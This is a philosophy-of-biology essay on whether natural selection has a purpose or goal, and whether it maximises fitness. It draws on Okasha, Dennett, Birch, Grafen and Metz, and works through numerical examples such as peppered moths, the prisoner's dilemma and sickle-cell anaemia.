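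## Can natural selection itself have a purpose?

Natural selection produced hearts, which have functions, and brains, which may represent goals. This does not show that natural selection itself has a purpose, because a process can lack properties that its products have. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) describes a common view that organisms behave in goal-directed ways but the evolutionary process that produced them has no goal. Whether this view is right about the process depends on what having a purpose requires.

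### A process with nothing behind it

On the selected-effects account, a thing gets its function from a history of selection. Some selection processes have such a history themselves. When someone catches an infection, immune cells whose antibodies bind well to the invader multiply, while those whose antibodies bind poorly tend to die off. Animals whose immune systems worked this way survived more infections and left more offspring, so this selection among cells within the body has the function of fighting infection. It malfunctions when it favours cells that attack healthy tissue.

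Natural selection as a whole has no history of this kind. As far as anyone knows, it never competed with rival processes, and no earlier selection process preserved it because of its effects.

Natural selection might have a function if it had the right kind of history. Suppose that life arises on a million planets. On some of them, inheritance is too inaccurate for selection to keep populations adapted, and life dies out. After a billion years, the planets that still have life are mostly those where selection works well. But these planets, like Garson's rocks on a beach, don't meet Millikan's definition of a function, which requires things that copy themselves, or Garson's, which requires things that share resources. If living planets seeded others with their own kind of inheritance and competed for places to seed, natural selection on those planets might have the function of keeping life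 going. Nothing suggests that this happened to life on Earth.

### Mutation, sex and lineages

Parts of the machinery that natural selection depends on do have a history of selection. Cells have enzymes that check newly copied DNA and repair mistakes. Organisms inherit the genes for these enzymes, and since far more mutations do harm than good, selection has presumably favoured enzymes that keep mistakes rare.

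It is harder to say whether mutation ever has the function of supplying selection with variation. Suppose one bacterium's repair enzyme breaks, so its descendants mutate a hundred times faster. Most of the mutations are useless or harmful, but one lets its bearer digest a new food. That bacterium's descendants take over, inheriting both the useful mutation and the broken enzyme. They succeed because they can digest the new food. The broken enzyme made that ability more likely to arise, but it has harmed most of its bearers ever since. If fast-mutating strains regularly beat slow ones because they found useful mutations sooner, selection would favor fast mutation for that reason, and producing variation could be its function.

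Sexual reproduction is a better candidate. When animals make eggs or sperm, matching chromosomes swap stretches of DNA in a process called crossing-over. This can separate a useful mutation from a harmful one nearby, so that selection can favour one and remove the other. If sex persists for this reason, one of its functions is to make selection more effective. But crossing-over also helps chromosomes to separate properly when cells divide, so it could have persisted even if it didn't make selection more effective.

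Selection can also change how later selection works without having the function of doing so. Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, discuss a 2009 book in which Godfrey-Smith suggests that small stretches of DNA became evolutionary units in their own right only after crossing-over had evolved. That may be a side effect of crossing-over, like the thumping of the heart. Kim Sterelny's contribution concerns evolvability, the potential for rich evolutionary change. The cells of a worker ant vary, reproduce and resemble their parent cells, yet very little can evolve among them. Bodies have mechanisms whose function is to suppress selection by holding back competition between their own cells, and cancer may result when these mechanisms fail.

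Sterelny treats evolvability as a feature of populations and lineages, not of individual organisms, so selection among lineages could act on it. Most asexual animal species seem to be recent offshoots of sexual ones, which suggests that asexual lineages don't last long. Perhaps sex is common partly because sexual lineages could adapt when conditions changed, while asexual ones died out. Sex would then have the function of keeping a lineage adaptable, on a definition that allows functions to come from selection among lineages. Such selection is slow, though, because there are far fewer lineages than organisms and they take much longer to replace one another.

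Even if all these proposals are right, they give functions to enzymes, to crossing-over or to a lineage's way of reproducing, not to natural selection itself. Selection among organisms could be said to have a function if selection among lineages preserved the conditions for it, but selection among lineages would still have none. This argument can't give every selection process a function, because the one furthest back has no other selection process behind it.

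### Easier ways to have a function

Cummins's causal-role account doesn't require a function to have a history. A moth population's continued match to the bark can be explained by mutation supplying colours, inheritance preserving them and predation removing the conspicuous moths. Relative to this analysis, selection has the function of removing badly hidden moths. The analysis is good by Cummins's standards because its steps are much simpler than the result and their order matters.

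But someone explaining how a hospital became full of drug-resistant bacteria can give an equally good analysis in which the function of selection is to remove the bacteria that the drugs can kill. Selection has as many causal-role functions as there are things it helps to explain. None of them is its general purpose, and none means that selection has failed when the moths die out.

The organisational account is stricter because it requires a part to help maintain a complex system that in turn maintains the part. Selection arguably meets this condition, since it continues only while the population survives, and a population that stops adapting may go extinct. But the self-maintaining system would have to be the population or the ecosystem, and it is uncertain whether either is organised in the right way. It couldn't be an individual moth, because the moth's body maintains itself from hour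 to hour and selection mostly affects it through predation. Selection also doesn't reliably maintain populations. The segregation distorter in fruit flies spreads by disabling sperm, and a gene of this kind on a sex chromosome could, if it spread unchecked, leave a population with too few members of one sex to survive.

### What do evolving populations return to?

A thing can have a goal without having a function, or have a goal that differs from its function. Okasha gives Wright's example of freshwater plankton, which move up and down during the day. They respond to light, so one can describe their goal as keeping the light around them constant. But the behaviour probably benefits them by keeping them away from predators. So natural selection might have a goal even if it has no function.

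The philosopher Ernest Nagel, following Gerd Sommerhoff, defined goal-directedness by plasticity and persistence. His example was the water content of human blood, which the body keeps at about 90 per cent. The kidneys remove more water when someone drinks a lot and less when someone sweats. Nagel saw that a marble in a bowl behaves similarly, because it comes to rest at the bottom wherever it starts. To exclude the marble, he added that the disturbance and the correction must be independent of each other. Kidneys could in principle keep working at the same rate while the blood became too watery, but a marble can't sit on a slope without gravity pulling it down.

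The peppered moths pass the first part of the test only while the bark stays the same colour. A goal of matching the bark would cover changes in its colour, but not the many populations that don't live on bark. The only description that covers all populations is something like "whatever traits leave the most offspring here and now", and even that fails if a trait's success depends on how common it is. For example, three types that each beat one rival and lose to the other can replace one another in an endless cycle.

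Fisher's sex ratio is a better case. Parents who produce the rarer sex have more grandchildren, so a population in which sons and daughters take the same resources to raise tends towards equal numbers, whichever sex is rarer, and returns there after a disturbance. But equal numbers needn't benefit the population. In a species whose fathers don't help to raise the young, a population with few males could often produce more offspring. Nagel's extra condition also seems to exclude this case, because the advantage of producing the rarer sex follows from its rarity, much as the pull on the marble follows from its being on a slope.

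The biologist Daniel McShea rejects the extra condition. The speed governor on an engine obeys physical laws just as a marble does, so he sees no principled way to count one and exclude the other. He proposes that goal-directed things share a structure in which a small entity moves within a larger field that guides it. A sea turtle returns to the beach where it hatched by following the earth's magnetic field, and if a current carries it off course, the field still guides it back. A bacterium likewise follows a chemical gradient to food. McShea argues that an evolving lineage is guided in the same way by its ecological surroundings, and that most large-scale trends in evolution would therefore be goal-directed.

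He considers trends such as the growth in body size over the history of life and the repeated combining of small organisms into larger ones, from bacteria to complex cells, many-celled bodies and colonies. He doesn't claim that anything intended these trends, or that they had to succeed. The goals can also be general, just as wanting to eat doesn't determine what one will eat. A trend that followed from probability or geometry alone wouldn't count.

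McShea is right that wings and eyes have evolved repeatedly from different starting points, and this does resemble plasticity. But his theory probably includes too much. Gravity is a field, so under his theory the marble and a river running downhill both seem to have goals. McShea also requires a field to be stable for a long time compared with the changes it guides, but in Britain tree bark changed about as fast as the peppered moths did. Sometimes the field consists partly of the evolving population itself, as with the sex ratio.

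Trends that have a lower limit raise a further difficulty. Suppose organisms can't survive below a certain size, and above it lineages grow and shrink at random. Average size will rise, because lineages that start near the limit have more room to grow than to shrink. McShea counts such a trend as goal-directed if selection enforces the limit. Yet if a large lineage happened to shrink a little, nothing would tend to make it large again, so the trend towards large size doesn't seem to show persistence.

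Okasha thinks that cases like Scheffler's cat, or his own example of a salmon whose home stream has dried up, defeat behavioural definitions in general. He suggests that if goal-directed processes have anything important in common, it is probably an inner state that represents the goal and helps to bring it about. The representation needn't be conscious. A salmon could have such a state, but a population of moths has nothing that represents the colour it is evolving towards. On this view, natural selection isn't goal-directed, even if populations reliably reach the same end.

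### Organisms as agents and nature as an agent

Biologists often write as if evolution involved agents. *Agential thinking* (Veit, 2021) defines this as modelling an entity or process "as making a choice in order to achieve a goal". Okasha's 2018 book, *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, divides it into two types. Type 1 treats something that evolved, usually an organism, as the agent. Wilson's review of the same title gives the example of a cactus that grows spines as a strategy for surviving among plant-eating animals. Type 2 treats natural selection itself as the agent, often called mother nature, who chooses good designs and throws out bad ones.

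Okasha defends type 1 on the condition that an organism's traits work together towards one overall goal, its fitness or inclusive fitness. Okasha calls this unity of purpose. A biologist might say, for example, that worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers because they want the queen's offspring to be reared instead. No bee has this thought, but the sentence summarises why the behaviour evolved. Describing functions could do the same for one trait at a time. Talking about what the bee wants also implies that its traits have unity of purpose.

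An organism's behaviour does not always serve a single purpose. The liver fluke, a parasite that must get into a sheep to complete its life cycle, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass every evening and clamp itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. Most of the ant's behaviour helps it survive and reproduce, but the climbing does the opposite, so a biologist who asks what the ant is trying to achieve will be confused. Conflicts between an organism's own genes can have a similar effect. Okasha thinks such cases are rare enough that describing organisms as agents captures a real pattern, because organisms have evolved ways of suppressing most internal conflict.

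Wilson objects that the unity condition is either too strict or too vague. If a single trait that evolved for some other reason destroys unity, then few organisms have it. If partial unity is enough, it is unclear when to stop treating the organism as the agent and start treating its genes as agents. In some flowering plants, for example, genes in the mitochondria make the plant's male parts sterile. Okasha would call this sterility a goal of those genes, not of the plant, but Wilson points out that one could also say the plant tolerates it. This is a fair objection to using unity as a strict test, but it is weaker against the idea that agent talk becomes less useful as internal conflict increases.

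In *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, Veit (2021) reports Okasha's objection that type 2 encourages a mistake about how evolution works. People who picture nature as a designer expect fitness to keep rising and organisms to end up perfectly adapted, but selection guarantees neither. Mathematics is needed to work out what it does guarantee. Veit agrees that type 2 probably does more harm than good and notes that Darwin was uneasy about it, though Hannah Rubin has defended type 2.

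Another reason to treat the two types differently is that selection lacks unity of purpose. It gives foxes better ears for hearing rabbits, and rabbits better ears for hearing foxes. It favours flukes that control ants, and it would favour ants that could resist them. A single agent behind all this would be working against itself almost everywhere. Fitness can't be mother nature's single aim, because the fitness of the fox and the fitness of the rabbit are different aims.

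### What mother nature can predict

Dennett is more willing than Okasha to talk about Mother Nature. He recommends the intentional stance, which means treating something as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. He thinks the stance is justified wherever it predicts well. For him, a thermostat and a person differ only in complexity, so there is no sharp line between really having a goal and merely behaving as if one had it.

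In evolution, the stance reveals what Dennett calls free-floating rationales. These are reasons that explain a design, such as the seagull's wings, but that nobody ever had in mind. A biologist can look for them much as an engineer might take apart a stranger's machine. If a cactus has spines because they keep grazing animals away, cacti that have long lived without grazers should tend to have fewer spines.

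That is a useful prediction, but it doesn't depend on mother nature. One can also get it by supposing that the cactus wants to avoid being eaten, or by asking which cacti would leave more offspring. To justify type 2 by its predictions, one would have to find some that the alternatives don't provide. Picturing a designer does suggest some, but not all of them are right. In a giraffe, a nerve that controls the voice box runs from the brain down the neck, loops around an artery near the heart and comes back up. Few engineers would choose that route. Dennett can rightly reply that mother nature has no foresight and has to work with what is already there. But then the explanation for the nerve is that its route was short in the giraffe's ancestors, and the designer adds very little.

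### Darwinian paranoia

In his 2009 book, Godfrey-Smith warned that agential thinking is hard to stop once it starts. He called the habit of seeing reasons, plots and strategies behind every evolutionary outcome "Darwinian paranoia", a phrase he borrowed from Richard Francis. There is some evidence that people slip into such habits easily. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed adults a short animation of two triangles and a circle moving in and out of a box, and the viewers attributed intentions to the shapes. As Veit argues, an explanation that appeals to people in this way may feel more informative than it is.

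Dennett answered that he had expected "a parade of Bad Examples" in the book and had found none. He also pointed out that Godfrey-Smith himself wrote of bodies suppressing the activities of their cells. In the exchange that Dennett and colleagues published, Godfrey-Smith replied that suppression is an ordinary causal notion. He objected only to the idea that evolution is a contest between agents, not to the study of adaptation or optimal design.

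He also gave an example of how that idea could mislead, from work by Jeff Fletcher and Michael Doebeli. Suppose some microbes have two genes. Version A of the first gene makes a chemical that helps neighbours, and so does version B of the second, but a microbe with both dies, so every surviving helper has either A or B. Suppose also that A types always interact with B types, while microbes that don't make the chemical interact only with each other. If making the chemical lowers a microbe's fitness by 1 and receiving it raises fitness by 3, each helper gains 2 and each non-helper gains 0. Both A and B spread, even though A's help never reaches another carrier of A. Someone who believed that altruism survives only if it benefits copies of the altruist's own gene would expect A to disappear.

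Someone who defends talk of agents could describe A and B as partners who trade favours. Godfrey-Smith thinks this adds nothing true to the statement that A and B types meet and each benefits the other. That seems right, but the example doesn't meet Dennett's demand, because it shows how somebody could make a mistake, not that anybody has.

One of Veit's examples is the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, which normally floats freely in broth. Mutants that produce a kind of glue stick together and form a mat at the surface, where there is more oxygen. Other mutants then appear that live in the mat without making glue. Biologists call them cheats, and as they multiply the mat falls apart. Paul Rainey and Benjamin Kerr suggested in 2010 that cheats might also be the mat's way of reproducing, since they can swim off and found new mats. In 2014 Katrin Hammerschmidt, Rainey and others compared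 groups whose life cycle included cheats with groups from which cheats were removed, and the groups with cheats had higher fitness. Veit argues that the idea looks simple in hindsight and that the word "cheat" may have kept people from thinking of it.

Corina Tarnita draws a similar lesson from another bacterium, *Myxococcus xanthus*. When food runs out, these bacteria gather into bodies where some form spores. In the laboratory, one strain that couldn't form spores without others caused cooperation to collapse. It later mutated into a new type that could form spores by itself and outcompeted its rivals. Tarnita recommends calling such bacteria "producers" and "non-producers" so that researchers remain open to the possibility that non-producers are useful.

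These are the best examples so far, but they are weaker than Veit suggests. Rainey and Kerr used the word "cheats" in their own title, so it didn't stop them from having the idea. Nobody has shown that researchers using neutral terms would have had it sooner. The harm seems to come from the disapproval "cheats" implies rather than from treating bacteria as agents, since "explorers" would treat them as agents just as much. The supposed agents in both cases are bacteria, so the cases concern type 1 and provide little evidence about whether talk of mother nature misleads people.

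### What would count as success?

Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, defends treating organisms, genes and some groups as agents, and judges the practice by whether it leads to new hypotheses and testable predictions. In his view, a biologist who asks which version of a trait would be best must have in mind an agent whose goal that version would serve, even if no real trait is ever optimal. He also thinks that people solve some problems more easily when they imagine agents with goals. If two choices of agent give the same predictions, he accepts both. For example, a white blood cell that swallows a bacterium can count as an agent pursuing its own inclusive fitness or as part of the whole body's response.

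Godfrey-Smith accepts that good results could justify agential thinking as a rule of thumb, but he wants the good and bad outcomes of research that used it added up and compared with the results of other methods. Veit also wants the benefits to outweigh the drawbacks, and he doubts that thinking about agents adds much once biologists have worked out what selection is acting on. Nobody in this debate has made the comparison Godfrey-Smith asks for, so Gardner's confidence and Veit's alarm both rest mainly on examples. Type 2 agential thinking has few favourable examples, because the predictions that people credit to mother nature usually follow from thinking about organisms.

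The two sides also disagree about what would follow if it proved useful to treat natural selection as though it had a purpose. Gardner compares agents to the perfectly straight lines and point masses that scientists use in models but that don't exist in nature. On that comparison, natural selection could lack a purpose no matter how useful it was to imagine one. Dennett would conclude that it had a purpose, because he thinks there is nothing more to having a goal than being successfully treated as though one had it.

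## Does natural selection maximise anything?

Okasha objects to picturing nature as a designer partly because it leads people to expect fitness to keep rising, which selection doesn't guarantee. Biologists disagree about how wrong that expectation is. Textbooks on animal behaviour commonly assume that natural selection maximises fitness within the limits an organism faces. Most population geneticists, who calculate how genes spread, doubt that anyone can justify this assumption. If it were true, fitness would be an objective function of natural selection, even if the process had no purpose.

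Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, distinguishes four claims that people might have in mind:

| | Mean fitness of the population | Fitness of each organism |
|---|---|---|
| Where evolution stops | MAX-A: a population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if its mean fitness is at a maximum | MAX-C: a population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if every organism has the feasible traits that maximise its own fitness |
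| Which way evolution moves | MAX-B: away from equilibrium, selection reliably pushes mean fitness up | MAX-D: away from equilibrium, selection reliably pushes the population towards a state in which every organism has those traits |

A population at a stable equilibrium stays close to it after a small disturbance. MAX-B and MAX-D allow that other causes, such as mutation, can stop the population from reaching the state selection pushes it towards.

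### When mean fitness rises and when it falls

Both claims about mean fitness are true of Sotala's peppered moths, whose fitness is 1 with two pale alleles, 0.75 with one and 0.5 with none. If the moths mate at random and *p* is the share of pale alleles, their mean fitness is 0.5 + 0.5*p*. It rises from 0.8 to 0.8375 as *p* goes from 0.6 to 0.675, and continues towards 1, its value when every allele is pale.

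Some models of natural selection assume one gene, random mating, types that differ only in their chances of survival, and survival chances that don't depend on how common each type is. According to Birch, mean fitness reliably rises in these models, and their stable equilibria are maxima of mean fitness. If any one of these assumptions is dropped, the result no longer holds in general.

In 1964 Patrick Moran built a model with two genes in which mean fitness falls over time and the population settles far from any maximum. He thought this discredited Sewall Wright's 1932 image of an "adaptive landscape", in which height stands for mean fitness and selection drives populations uphill.

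A simpler example than Moran's shows how mean fitness can fall when it depends on two genes. In this example, organisms have one copy of each gene. AB and ab organisms have a fitness of 1 because their alleles work well together, while the mismatched types, Ab and aB, have a fitness of 0.8. At first, half the population is AB and half is ab. If they mate at random and their offspring inherit the two genes independently, half of the matings are between unlike types, and half of the offspring of those matings are mismatched. A quarter of the next generation is therefore mismatched, and mean fitness drops from 1 to 0.95. It drops again to about 0.93 in the generation after that, even though selection works against the mismatched types in both generations.

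Mean fitness can fall even when offspring are exact copies of their parents, if an organism's fitness depends on what others do. The prisoner's dilemma is a standard model of this. When two cooperators meet, each gets 3, and when two defectors meet, each gets 1. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Suppose that these payoffs are numbers of offspring, that offspring behave as their parents did, and that organisms meet at random. If a share *x* of the population cooperates, then

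cooperators' fitness = 3*x*

defectors' fitness = 5*x* + (1 − *x*) = 4*x* + 1

mean fitness = *x*(3*x*) + (1 − *x*)(4*x* + 1) = 1 + 3*x* − *x*²

Defectors always do better, since 4*x* + 1 is greater than 3*x* whatever *x* is. Cooperators therefore become rarer, and mean fitness falls from nearly 3, when almost everyone cooperates, towards 1. For example, if 90 per cent of the population cooperates at first, mean fitness is 2.89. After five generations 31 per cent cooperate and mean fitness is 1.84. After eight generations fewer than 1 per cent cooperate and mean fitness is 1.02. The model has no mutation or chance, so selection alone drives the population towards the lowest possible mean fitness.

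The prisoner's dilemma is a counterexample to both claims about mean fitness, because the population of defectors is also a stable equilibrium. Birch reports that in models where fitness depends on how common each type is, mean fitness is rarely at a maximum at equilibrium. In some of these models, the population evolves to a point where fitness is at a minimum and then splits into two diverging types.

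### Does each organism end up with the best traits?

In a population of defectors, no individual can do better by changing strategy alone, since a lone cooperator would get 0 instead of 1. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. It satisfies MAX-C if the "best" trait means the best response to the rest of the population. MAX-C is also closer than MAX-A to how ecologists reason when they ask what an animal would do if it were trying to maximise its fitness.

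But sickle-cell anaemia seems to be a counterexample to MAX-C. People with one copy of the sickle-cell allele are resistant to malaria, people with two copies have anaemia, and people with none have neither. Suppose that where malaria is common, their fitnesses are 1, 0.2 and 0.9 respectively. With random mating, the population settles where one allele in nine is the sickle-cell version. About 20 per cent of babies then have one copy, 79 per cent have none and 1 per cent have two. Mean fitness is as high as random mating allows, yet four babies in five lack the fittest combination. People with one copy can't take over the population because, on average, half the children of two such people have either no copies or two.

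The same numbers are also evidence against MAX-D. In a population where the two alleles are equally common, half of all babies are carriers. Selection makes the sickle-cell allele rarer because people with two copies have such low fitness, and the share of carriers falls from a half to a fifth. Selection has therefore moved the population away from the state in which everyone has the fittest traits.

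Peter Hammerstein argued in 1996 that such equilibria are temporary. He compared an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several stops before the last one, which he argued would be a Nash equilibrium. For example, a mutation might eventually make people resistant to malaria without giving any of them anaemia, and it would spread. Birch thinks Hammerstein's argument supports MAX-C only if the environment stays the same for long enough and the right mutations can arise. We can't tell from theory whether these conditions hold, because that depends on the history of each trait.

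### Fisher's fundamental theorem

Mean fitness can fall under selection, as it does in the prisoner's dilemma and in an example that Ronald Fisher constructed in 1941. Yet a theorem he published in 1930 may seem to prove MAX-B, the claim that selection reliably pushes mean fitness up. Fisher called it the fundamental theorem of natural selection and compared it to the second law of thermodynamics. On the older reading, the rate at which a population's mean fitness rises equals the population's additive genetic variance in fitness, which is the part of the variation that comes from alleles' separate effects rather than from particular combinations of alleles. Since a variance can't be negative, this reading wrongly implies that mean fitness can never fall.

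In 1972 George Price proposed a reading on which the theorem is true. It concerns only part of the change in mean fitness. To calculate that part, one first finds the straight line that best predicts an organism's fitness from the number of copies it has of an allele. The slope of this line reflects the allele's average effect. One then works out how mean fitness would change if the alleles' frequencies changed as they actually do but their average effects stayed the same. In a model with separate generations, the answer is

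partial change in mean fitness = σ²ₐ / *W*

Here σ²ₐ is the additive genetic variance in fitness and *W* is mean fitness before the change.

In the moth example, each pale allele adds 0.25 to a moth's fitness, so the additive variance is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.25² = 0.03. Dividing this by the mean fitness of 0.8 gives 0.0375, which equals the rise in mean fitness. The partial change equals the total change here because a pale allele's effect on fitness stays the same.

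In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, mean fitness can fall under selection. When 90 per cent of the population cooperates, the variance in fitness is 0.9 × 0.1 × (4.6 − 2.7)², or about 0.325. Dividing this by the mean fitness of 2.89 gives a partial change of +0.112, but the total change in mean fitness that generation is about −0.075. The difference of −0.187 arises because everyone now meets fewer cooperators.

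Whether the theorem supports MAX-B depends on whether the partial change is the part that selection causes. Birch, like the geneticist Warren Ewens before him, denies that it is. Everyone's fitness fell because selection made cooperators rarer, so selection caused the fall as well as the rise. In 2008 Okasha suggested reading the theorem as a claim about what selection does in a constant environment, where an allele's environment includes the other alleles in the population. Birch answers that if alleles' effects depend on how common they are, selection can't act while this environment stays constant, because selection changes how common they are. He thinks the suggestion only restates that mean fitness rises when these complications are absent. He grants that the theorem may be valuable in other ways. On Ewens's interpretation, for example, the partial change is the part one can calculate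 without knowing who mates with whom.

In *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, Grafen (2018) defends the view that Birch rejects. He divides the change in mean fitness into three parts and attributes only one, Fisher's partial change, to selection. Another part comes from how alleles combine in organisms. For example, if everyone in a population carried one sickle-cell allele, mean fitness would drop from 1 to 0.775 in the next generation, because a quarter of the babies would have no copies and a quarter would have two, even though the alleles would still be equally common. Grafen argues that selection can't be responsible for this kind of change, because average height could shift in the same way in a population where everyone had the same fitness. His argument is persuasive, and it also accounts for the first drop in the two-gene example.

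The remaining part comes from changes in the fitness of each type, such as when defectors lose fitness because there are fewer cooperators to exploit. Grafen excludes this part because it comes after selection has acted, and selection has no foresight. This argument is weaker, because a process without foresight can still cause later effects, as a landslide does when it dams a river and causes a flood.

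Even if Grafen is right about what selection does at a given moment, it doesn't follow that selection maximises fitness. He leaves that question aside and defends the weaker claim that selection is an improving process. In the prisoner's dilemma, his measure of improvement is positive in every generation that has both cooperators and defectors, but the population still approaches its lowest possible mean fitness.

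### Formal Darwinism

In earlier work, Grafen tried to justify the ecologists' habit of treating organisms as if they were maximising their own fitness. He calls this project Formal Darwinism. It uses a version of an equation that Price published in 1970 to describe how selection changes gene frequencies:

change in average *p* = Cov(*w*, *p*) / average *w*

Here *w* is an organism's number of offspring and *p* is a score for something it inherits, such as the share of its colour alleles that are pale. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *p*), is positive if organisms with higher scores tend to have more offspring. In the moth example it is 0.06. Dividing this by the average number of offspring, 0.8, gives 0.075, the rise in the share of pale alleles from 0.6 to 0.675.

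Grafen combines this equation with a method that economists use to model rational choice, in which one specifies a set of possible strategies and a quantity to maximise. To connect the two, he defines two terms. There is *scope for selection* if the average of some possible inherited score would change in the next generation. There is *potential for positive selection* if selection would favour some feasible trait if an organism had it. He then proves four links:

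1. If every organism has the best feasible traits, there is neither scope nor potential.
2. If all organisms fall short of the best by the same amount, there is potential but no scope.
3. If organisms differ in fitness, there is scope, and the change in each gene's frequency equals its covariance with relative fitness.
4. If there is neither scope nor potential, every organism has the best feasible traits.

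The proofs assume that there is no mutation, inheritance is fair and all organisms face the same problems. The original version also assumed that organisms don't affect one another's fitness. In 2006 Grafen extended the links to social behaviour by making inclusive fitness the quantity to maximise.

Birch accepts the proofs but denies that they establish MAX-C. The proofs would establish it only if populations were at a stable equilibrium exactly when there was neither scope nor potential for selection. Sickle-cell anaemia is a counterexample. At the stable equilibrium there is scope, because people differ in fitness, and potential, because selection would favour resistance to malaria without anaemia. A population in which everyone carried one copy of the sickle-cell allele would have neither, since everyone would already have the best feasible traits, but it would last only one generation.

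The links don't establish MAX-D either, because they don't show that a population gets closer to having the best traits over time. One gene might spread because it does better than its immediate rivals, then another might replace it in the same way, with no lasting improvement. Grafen's proofs apply equally to such a population and to one that steadily improves.

Grafen himself wrote in 2014 that the awkward cases might "call into question the meaning and value of the links". He still concluded that biologists should generally expect something close to fitness maximisation, except in particular kinds of circumstances. Birch thinks this overstates the result, because the links don't show how common those circumstances are. Birch seems to be right, and Grafen had noted in 2008 that the links don't directly specify when to expect organisms to have the best traits.

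### Can a rare mutant spread?

Other biologists have asked whether evolution maximises any function of an organism's traits, even one that isn't fitness as usually defined. Fitness itself has several definitions, including lifetime offspring and growth rate. In *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, Smith, Doulcier and colleagues give the example of organisms that reproduce at a rate of 0.2 and die at a rate of 0.1. On average they have 0.2 / 0.1 = 2 offspring in a lifetime, and their numbers grow at a rate of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Organisms that reproduce and die twice as fast also have two offspring in a lifetime, but their numbers grow at a rate of 0.2, so selection will favour them after a disaster that leaves plenty of room.

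Invasion fitness is a more general measure. Metz and Geritz (2016), in *Frequency dependence 3.0*, define it as the long-run average rate, per individual, at which a rare mutant's numbers would grow in the environment created by the residents, the types already established. The environment is everything outside an individual that affects its survival and reproduction. Most of this theory assumes that offspring are copies of their parents.

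The notation *s*(Y|X) stands for the invasion fitness of mutants of type Y among residents of type X. The mutants have some chance of spreading if *s*(Y|X) is positive, and none otherwise. The chance can be small. Smith and colleagues mention a 1927 calculation by J. B. S. Haldane implying that a mutation with a 1 per cent advantage has only about a 2 per cent chance of escaping early extinction.

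An established type always has an invasion fitness of zero in its own environment, because its numbers can't keep growing or shrinking for ever. This is true however much its members improve, so if evolution maximises something, it can't do so by raising the invasion fitness of established types from one generation to the next.

Natural selection might maximise a score that depends only on an organism's traits. An optimisation principle is a function φ that gives each type such a score, so that the highest score shows where evolution ends, whatever constraints there are on the possible types. Gyllenberg, Metz and Service (2011) explain in *When do optimisation arguments make evolutionary sense?* that the function has to work under any constraint because otherwise one could always find the end points by some other method and then make up a function that peaks there. If φ is an optimisation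 principle, a type Y can spread in a population of type X when φ(Y) is greater than φ(X), and can't when it is smaller.

*When Does Evolution Optimise?* (Metz, Mylius and Diekmann, 2008) includes a model of nesting birds that has an optimisation principle. To illustrate the model with made-up numbers, suppose there are 100 nest sites and each bird that gets one raises three young. Half of the 100 parents and 300 young survive the winter. In spring, the 200 survivors compete at random for the 100 sites, and those that fail to get one disappear.

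A mutant that can raise four young has a 1 in 2 chance of getting a site. If it does, it and its young make five birds, half of which survive the winter. One mutant in spring therefore becomes 0.5 × 5 × 0.5 = 1.25 mutants the next spring, on average, so the mutants spread. Once they have replaced the old type, 250 birds compete for the 100 sites, and the chance of getting one falls to 2 in 5. A bird of the old type would now leave only 0.4 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.8 birds, so the old type can't come back. In this model evolution maximises the number of young that a bird with a site can raise, and so minimises a bird's chance of getting a site.

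### Everything through one number

The birds have an optimisation principle because their environment affects them through a single number, the chance of getting a site. Metz and colleagues proved that this is true in general. An optimisation principle exists if and only if the environment affects the sign of invasion fitness through one number with a monotonic effect. The effect is monotonic if raising the number can turn a type that would die out into one that would spread, but never the reverse. In symbols, there must be a score φ for traits and a score ψ for environments such that the growth rate of type Y in environment E always has the same sign as

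φ(Y) + ψ(E)

Only the sign matters, because it determines whether a mutant can spread. As better types replace worse ones, φ rises and ψ falls, so evolution leaves the best possible types in the worst possible environment. Metz and colleagues therefore call ψ a pessimisation principle.

No such score can exist if three types beat each other in a circle. Suppose that A can spread among B, B can spread among C, and C can spread among A. An optimisation principle would have to satisfy

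φ(A) > φ(B) > φ(C) > φ(A)

A's score would then be higher than itself, which is impossible. A single circle of this kind rules out an optimisation principle for the whole model. Such circles exist in nature. In 2002 Benjamin Kerr and colleagues described three strains of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, one of which makes a poison that kills a second, sensitive strain. The third strain is resistant, and it outgrows the poisoner because making the poison slows growth. The sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one because resistance also slows growth.

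There is also no optimisation principle if each of two types can spread when it is rare, since each would need a higher score than the other. Fisher's sex ratio is an example, because parents who produce the rarer sex always have the advantage. The same problem arises if neither type can spread when it is rare.

Mats Gyllenberg and Robert Service proved in 2011 that, given some mild technical assumptions, these are the only obstacles. An optimisation principle exists if and only if two conditions hold:

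(a) *s*(Y|X) is positive exactly when *s*(X|Y) is negative.

(b) If *s*(Y|X) and *s*(Z|Y) are both zero or more, then so is *s*(Z|X).

The prisoner's dilemma satisfies both conditions when the only types are cooperators and defectors. Defectors can spread among cooperators but not the reverse, so a function that scores defectors 1 and cooperators 0 is an optimisation principle. Evolution maximises this function while mean fitness falls. An optimisation principle ranks types by which can replace which, so a high score needn't mean that a population is doing well.

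### How often does evolution optimise?

Small changes to a model can remove its optimisation principle. Gyllenberg and colleagues compare four models of a disease whose strains differ in how easily they spread and how quickly they kill. In the first model, crowding lowers the hosts' birth rate, and a strain's success depends only on how many uninfected hosts there are. Suppose a host infected with one strain infects each uninfected host at a rate of 0.01 a year and dies at a rate of 1 a year. The strain needs 100 uninfected hosts to keep going, because new infections then balance deaths (0.01 × 100 = 1). A strain with rates of 0.02 and 1.5 needs only 75. It spreads until only 75 uninfected hosts are left, which is too few for the first strain. Evolution in this model therefore minimises the number of uninfected hosts that a strain needs.

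In the second model, uninfected hosts start fights that can kill any host. Evolution still maximises a function of the strain's traits, but a different one. In the third model, uninfected hosts also become more aggressive as their numbers grow. Having more uninfected hosts helps a strain up to a point, beyond which fights kill infected hosts too quickly. Because the effect is no longer monotonic, there is no optimisation principle. In the fourth model, infected hosts start fights too. The strain's success now depends on the numbers of both infected and uninfected hosts, which can't be reduced to a single number, so again there is no optimisation principle.

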